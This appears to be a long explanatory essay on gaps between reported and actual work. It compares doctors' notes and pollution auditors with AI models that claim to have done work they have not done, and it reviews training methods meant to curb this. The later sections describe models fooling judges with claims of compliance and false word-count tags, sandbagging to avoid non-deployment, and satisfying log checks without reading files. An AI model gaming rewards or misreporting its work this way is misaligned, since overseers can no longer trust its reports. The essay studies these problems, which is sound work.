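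In the review of systems, doctors documented a median of 14 systems, while the recordings supported a median of 5. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 systems in the notes, or 38.5%. More than half of the notes contained a statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the recordings confirmed 707 of 1,304 systems, or 54.2%.

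For the physical examination, the researchers counted only entries that implied a visible action. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because the doctor would have had to use a stethoscope, while a remark that the patient was breathing easily did not. Observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 checkable entries, or 53.2%.

The researchers already gave the doctors some benefit of the doubt in these figures. When a symptom could belong to more than one system, they classified it to maximize the number of systems discussed and minimize the number claimed.

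The unsupported entries followed a pattern. The table gives the number of examinations recorded in the notes and the number of those that observers could not confirm.

| Reason for the visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genital examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
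| Abdominal, urinary or genital problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Doctors nearly always carried out the examination that the complaint called for, and the unsupported entries were mostly about other parts of the body, which probably limited the harm. But another doctor who later reads one of these notes can't tell the real findings from the unsupported ones, and a false "normal" could matter if the first diagnosis is wrong. A coding agent that skips files is in a worse position than these doctors, because it often can't know which file contains the defect until it opens it.

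American billing rules help explain why anyone would record an examination that added nothing to the patient's care. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the government's main health insurance programmes, began tying payment to what doctors document. Insurers can't watch the visit, so they rely on the note. A doctor who asks about five body systems and records five may have a weaker case for a high payment than one who asks about five and records 14. The insurer checks whether items appear in the note, much like a judge that adds up points for what an AI model's response contains.

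Extra entries also take almost no effort in electronic records, because software can fill in a standard set of normal findings. Doctors have to delete the entries for anything that wasn't done, so one who leaves the template unchanged can produce an inaccurate note without deciding to lie.

Berdahl and colleagues did not collect billing codes or measure template use, so they can't show how much billing or templates contributed. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether different billing pressures would change the notes, and each doctor behaved similarly at both. This is only weak evidence against billing as a cause, because both hospitals may have faced enough pressure to encourage long notes. They recommended that insurers consider removing the billing incentive, and noted that the government had announced changes to its documentation rules for office visits, starting in 2021.

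The study was small, and all nine doctors belonged to one training programme. Observers may also have missed some of the work, because most were undergraduates who might not notice an examination that a doctor would, and they did not see every contact with the patient. A senior doctor also signed each note and could edit it, so some entries may describe the senior doctor's work. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not a typical difference of nine systems in visits that lasted a median of 6.6 minutes.

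### Doctors who review AI-written messages

California has made a review of AI text legally important. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills do not need one.

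The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments that legislators made before the bill passed. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

The exemption is defensible because a doctor who checks a draft carefully and takes responsibility for it has done much the same job as one who dictated a letter, and a notice might make the patient distrust sound advice. But the law does not define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review, so a clinic that wants to avoid the notice might accept a glance before sending. Patients can't tell how careful the review was, because they see the same unmarked message whether a doctor wrote it, studied it or skimmed it.

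A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) suggests how much such a review might catch. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies.

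On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 53 of the 80 chances to catch one. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each draft, so the misses must have been spread almost evenly, and no single draft explains the result. Only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

These doctors may well have read every word. If so, a claim that a licensed provider had read and reviewed the messages would have been true for most of the faulty replies. But the review missed errors that patients would expect it to catch, much like the coding model that opened a faulty proof and approved it. The researchers could detect the problem only because they knew which drafts were faulty.

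Four faulty drafts are too few to give a general rate, and doctors may take more care with real patients whose histories they know. The summary also doesn't compare the drafts with replies that doctors wrote themselves, which contain mistakes too. Evidence from clinics is somewhat more reassuring. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. Those edits show that clinicians were paying attention, but not that they caught the dangerous errors, since someone can shorten a reply or soften its tone and still leave a wrong dose in it.

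Faulty AI advice can also make a reviewer less accurate than no advice would. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a legislator's account of a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model. The legislator cited the study to argue for a further bill, AB 1979, which would require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgement. That duty goes beyond reading, but a regulator would find it even harder to verify.

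### Who paid the pollution auditors

In each of these hospital cases, someone found a gap between what was reported and what was done. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried to close such a gap in pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired, paid and checked, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

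Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to both the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a client, and one known for leniency could expect more work.

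Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificate for a false report. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably often skipping measurements and making up the readings. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

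The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant had no control over their pay.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
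- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

For the last change, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant $p$:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{repeat reading}}{\text{standard deviation of the repeat readings}}$$

One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water uses up. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Repeat readings at plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 28 at a plant where the repeat reading was 191 would score (28 − 191)/203, or about −0.8. The researchers averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate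 quarter 35,000.

One weakness of the formula is that overstating one pollutant can cancel out understating another. But an auditor who invented the readings would find this hard to exploit without knowing the true values.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings, without warning the auditors, at a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare false reporting under the two systems.

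| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors placed within the limit, compared with repeat measurements | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of readings over the limit, but repeat measurements showed that the true readings were widely scattered and 59% were over it. This ruled out the possibility that plants had saved money by reducing their pollution just enough to pass. Someone who read only the reports might have noticed the cluster just below the limit, but could not have ruled out that explanation.

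The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 81%, but auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the repeat measurements supported.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one, where the plant no longer controlled the auditors' pay and someone might repeat their measurements. Because the comparison was within the same firms, the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

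Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system had a large influence on the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

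The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution substantially without reaching the limit, which matches how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports reduced pollution mainly where they were likely to bring a serious penalty.

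### Which change deserves the credit

Because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, it is strong evidence that the four changes together made reports more accurate and reduced pollution. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, since every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would weigh the risk of being caught by repeat measurements against the value of a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to cover the laboratory work would still have a reason to skip it. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the results, because a firm that worked under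 both systems had the extra money in both.

Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year. When accuracy pay started, reported pollution at these plants jumped by an estimated 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution. However, all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so anything else that changed for them at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

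The evidence that repeat measurements alone improve accuracy is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a reading at one of their plants had recently been repeated, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they stress that the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution causes. They followed the system for only two years and warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

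## Changes to training that tie the statement to the work

The Gujarat reform made auditors more truthful by changing what they gained from a false reading. Developers can similarly try changing what they reward a model for. Some have changed the rubric or how they combine a judge's verdicts. Others reward a model for judging its own answers correctly, or for admitting that it failed.

### A criterion against self-praise

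*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric. These require the response to be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

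Much of these criteria's effect comes from how the researchers calculated the reward. A response scored 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has eight ordinary criteria plus the two new ones, and a complete response meets six of the eight and both new ones. Adding a closing claim of compliance leads the judge to mark the other two ordinary criteria as met, but violates one of the new ones. If the reward were the share of criteria marked as met, the claim would raise the score from 8/10 to 9/10. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the response scores 0 with or without the claim.

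The model trained with the all-or-nothing rule also scored higher on AdvancedIF, the researchers' own test. On average, 58.1% of its responses met every criterion, compared with 53.6% for a model rewarded for the share of criteria it met. But AdvancedIF gives no partial credit either, so it favours a model trained with the all-or-nothing rule.

The evidence for the two new criteria is a single pair of responses to a teacher who asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the criteria follows most of its jokes with a note on which requirements the joke meets, then adds a statement that the set is suitable and repeats the set more than once. The model trained with the criteria gives five jokes and nothing else. He and colleagues say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how often such claims appeared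 with and without the criteria.

The cleaner response doesn't clearly follow the request any better, since the teacher wanted about half of the jokes to mention fruit or vegetables and all five do. The researchers' example for the better judge has the same weakness. A parent asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. Under the original judge, the model ends with a false tally of its exclamation marks and a series of rewrites. Under the better judge, it writes a tidy invitation with ten exclamation marks. Penalising the claim removed a misleading statement from both responses, but the model still got the counts wrong.

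The complete method raised the AdvancedIF average from 51.4% to 58.1%. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the response follows the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room left to improve.

A ban on self-evaluation suits tasks like these because the response contains all of the work. It could do harm in a file review, where an agent that truthfully reports reading 25 of 40 files is also evaluating itself. A judge that applied the ban broadly would penalise that useful disclosure.

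### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric lets a model collect the same easy points at every step of training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make those points less dependable. At each step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

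Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps it for this step. The program uses the same criteria for all responses to a question in one step because GRPO compares those responses with one another.

Randomly removing criteria adds more noise to a lead that rests on one criterion than to an equal lead spread across several. Suppose one response is 4 points ahead of its group because of one criterion, and another is 4 points ahead because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the first is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second is usually near 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The model should therefore learn tricks that satisfy one criterion more slowly than it learns to give broadly better answers. The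 researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

The experiment used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained on the medical and scientific questions from RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to questions from other sources. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

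| | No criteria removed | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, late score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, late share of criteria credited only by the training judge | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, late score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, late share of criteria credited only by the training judge | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

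Removing criteria mainly slowed a decline. In science, the ordinary model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the model trained with about half the criteria removed still fell 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than either method did later. But knowing when to stop requires an independent measure, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

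The ordinary model's late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of those in science reached the length limit. With about half the criteria removed, the science model met more of the criteria that call for analysis. The stronger judge passed 64.8% of the criteria about limitations, up from 52.4%, and 55.9% of those asking for a comparison, up from 41.9%.

Rubrics often have several criteria that reward the same thing, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward advice to see a doctor and each has a 50% chance of removal, the chance of removing all three is one in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and removing each group as a unit, which would raise that chance to one in two. The grouped version scored higher than the basic one in both subjects and at every model size.

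Neither version is likely to stop a response from simply claiming to meet the whole rubric. If "The response meets the rubric criteria" leads the judge to wrongly pass every criterion, the response earns full marks no matter which criteria are removed. Random removal works against text that satisfies a few particular criteria, and the researchers didn't test it against claims that cover them all.

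### Criteria that count only together

When a reward is a sum, a response can make up for a missing essential with several easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this happening in medical training and changes the sum to prevent it. A language model sorts each rubric into two to five groups before training begins, and a group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds:

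$$\tilde{s}_g = \prod_{i \in g} q_i$$

In this formula, $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so failing one criterion makes the whole group worth 0. The method, called ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, which specifies something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the response contains.

An invented rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Three concern an emergency: telling the parent to call an ambulance, explaining why, and putting that instruction at the start. The other three concern fluids, rest and checking the temperature. A response that gives all the advice but leaves the call for an ambulance until the end earns 5/6, or 0.83, if the criteria are summed. It earns 0.5 if each set of three is a group that gets credit only when all its criteria are met.

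*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. One edit named a relevant item without analysing it, which is close to announcing a step without doing it. This raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points and ProRubric's by 2.2, but lowered a reward that simply grouped the original criteria by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the ordinary reward by only 0.9 points and ProRubric's by 2.2. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved each reward by about one point, so even ProRubric's penalty for losing the key advice was small.

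The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
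|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The ProRubric model wrote about 5,300 characters and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because shortening the first model's answers hardly changed their appropriateness.

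ProRubric recovered only part of the loss. The trained model still scored 17 points below the untrained one on appropriateness, and its answers were about three times as long. Group scores are still added together, so a response can gain by satisfying an extra group. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric without any grouping or rewriting, which counts against the idea that scoring criteria separately is always harder to game. In science, though, the single score helped much less than ProRubric.

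Training the model to imitate RubricHub's sample responses, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered the model's scores on two sets of factual exam questions by more than five points each. In this experiment the reward did more damage than the copied text, whereas in the study by Wang and colleagues the problem seems to have started with the copied text.

### Scoring a model's verdict on its own answer

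None of these rubric changes gives the judge new evidence about whether a review took place. In mathematics, a program can provide some. The model solves a problem, then reads its own solution and decides whether it is correct. The program checks the solution against the known answer and rewards the model for a correct solution and for an accurate verdict. The model is therefore rewarded for saying its answer passed a check only when the answer is right. Researchers who trained models this way reported more correct solutions and more accurate self-checks.

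A model can still exploit a simple version of this reward. If 90% of its solutions are correct, it can call them all correct without checking them and earn 90% of the available reward for checking. The incentive to do this grows as the model improves. A developer could remove it by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in the checking stage, so that giving the same verdict every time would be right only half the time.

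The method needs an answer to compare with, which legal memos and medical explanations lack. For a file review, the log is a partial substitute. A developer could ask the agent to list the files it had not opened and have a program score the list against the log. That would reward the agent for accurately reporting which files it had opened, but it wouldn't show how carefully the agent had read them.

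### Tasks that nobody can finish

A developer can also choose tasks whose outcome is known in advance. If a task is impossible, any claim to have completed it is false, so the checker can recognise the false claim without a log. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes training on such tasks. OpenAI gave the model coding jobs that needed a network connection it didn't have, search tools that returned errors, and questions about missing images. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

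The system card compares the resulting model, gpt-5-thinking, with the earlier o3. A deceptive response here is one that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | Deceptive responses from o3 | Deceptive responses from gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
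| Sample representing real conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they are better evidence that the model learned what it was trained to do than of how far that learning extends to other tasks. The last row, which comes from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, is more informative about ordinary use. On a separate validation set, 81% of the monitor's alarms were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The two models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of the impossible tasks.

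The later GPT-5.6 models' misleading reports in OverclaimBench suggest that the lesson may not carry over to long, tedious jobs that the agent could finish. Training on large sets of files, with a program checking the log, would address this problem more directly. The developer would also have to keep rewarding completed work, or the model could learn to stop early and report the work as unfinished.

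### A separate reward for confessing

Training discourages honest admissions when they lower the score of the answers they accompany. For example, an agent that took a shortcut the judge won't notice earns 1 if it keeps quiet and perhaps 0 if it mentions the shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to confess, and a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. An admission can't lower the reward for the answer, so a model that took the shortcut can earn 1 for the answer and another 1 for admitting it.

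The confession has a fixed structure in which the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer did, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used this procedure in 25% of training episodes.

The judge of the confession can also be fooled, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should still be the easier way to earn the reward. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. A lie in the confession also has a 50% chance of working. But the model can confess honestly by pointing to the exact line where it cheated, and this is more likely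 to be rewarded than lying as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this idea by training a model with a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to claim compliance by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their real length. The judge increasingly accepted these claims as training went on. Meanwhile, the model confessed more often, until it admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. OpenAI did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement that reward caused.

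On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking that had been trained to confess both broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model broke its instructions 40% of the time, for instance, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

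Nearly all the missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. This is reassuring about the model's willingness to confess, but it also shows that the method can miss problems the model doesn't recognize. For example, the model that approved a faulty proof after silently correcting the bad step might sincerely report that it did nothing wrong.

The training may also have made confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The biggest change was that the model more often called its bad behaviour a failure instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. These more decisive confessions are more useful to a reader, but OpenAI's researchers had found no deliberate omissions even before confession training, so there may have been little dishonesty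 to remove.

It is also uncertain how much the separation matters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic researchers improved models' self-reports by training them to be more honest in ordinary conversation. The separate honest channels the researchers tried did no better. *Split Personality Training* takes separation further by training a small set of extra weights for honest reporting, which stay switched off while the main model answers. Training these weights can't change the main answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce those answers.

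### Whether a confession could become a routine phrase

A confession such as "I may not have met every requirement" would be as uninformative as a generic limitation notice. The required structure makes such a vague confession harder to give, because the model must report whether it followed each instruction. It could still list minor faults and leave out a serious one.

Admitting a cheat gets more reward than omitting it only if the judge is more likely to catch the omission than to reject the honest account. Suppose the judge catches the omission of an obvious cheat half the time and wrongly rejects an honest account of it 5% of the time. Omitting the cheat then gets an average reward of 0.5, and admitting it gets 0.95. For a subtle cheat, the judge might catch the omission only 2% of the time and reject an honest account 10% of the time because it misunderstands the explanation. Omitting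 the cheat then gets 0.98, and admitting it gets 0.90. Confession training should therefore work best on the violations that are easiest to explain.

A true confession can leave out the important part, as one result from Barak and colleagues shows. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the instructions warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. Confessions seemed to get worse on this test after training. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. A reader would learn that the answers were wrong but might assume the model was unable to do better.

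Specific details don't guarantee a true confession either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examines whether models confess to habits that researchers have implanted. A comparison model that had learned from a harmless teacher also gave a specific, alarming confession, but it matched none of the implanted habits. The model's stated goals were stock ones about maximising engagement and collecting data, and most of the details came from the question. That model had not been through OpenAI's training, but its answer shows what a routine confession could look like.

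OpenAI's researchers noticed that their confession judge tends to give longer confessions higher scores, and that false admissions rose slightly on some tests. Both would be early signs to watch for in a larger training run. A developer could check for stock confessions by comparing what the model admits after good answers with what it admits after bad ones. If the two look alike, the confessions don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

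Confessions also don't stop the behaviour they report. The model keeps its reward for a dishonest answer, and a user who sees only that answer is no better informed. Confessions help only if someone asks for them, reads them and acts on them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked but never mention a problem nobody asked about. In their early comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the model's reasoning, although many of the tests concerned hidden influences on an answer, which confessions were not designed to report.

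### What checking costs and what it teaches

A program can easily check whether lines from a file reached an agent. But a capable model or a person has to read the log, which may be far longer than the final report, to judge whether the agent understood those lines or whether a test supports its conclusion. During training, this reading has to be repeated for every response to every question. Requiring the judge to quote its evidence takes less work, but it helps only when the evidence is in the response.

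Spot checks would reduce the cost, as they did in Gujarat, where colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, but GRPO complicates the idea. In the invented group described earlier, four agents do the work and earn 0.9 after the length penalty, while four only claim to have done it and earn 1. If a developer checks the logs for one question in five and gives false claims 0, a false claim earns 0.8 on average. That is less than the 0.9 for honest work, so the checks seem frequent enough.

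But GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. In an unchecked group, honest work then has an advantage of −1 and the false claim +1. In a checked group, the signs are reversed. With four groups in five unchecked, the average advantage of honest work is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1), or −0.6, so training pushes the model towards false claims. The developer would have to check more than half of the questions to make that average positive. Leaving out the division would also solve the problem in this example, because honest work would then have an advantage of −0.05 in each unchecked group and +0.45 in each checked one, for an average of +0.05.

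A model can also learn to satisfy each new check without doing the work. If the reward requires a line from every file to appear in the log, an agent can print the first line of all forty files with one command and ignore the rest of their contents. A judge that penalises the claim "all instructions are followed" may still accept a subtler assurance. Developers can close each loophole once they find it, but to find it they need a measure that the model has not been trained to satisfy. Yang and colleagues could see their models getting worse because they never used the stronger judge's scores as part of the reward. If they had trained on those scores as well, they would have needed another judge to check whether the answers were improving.
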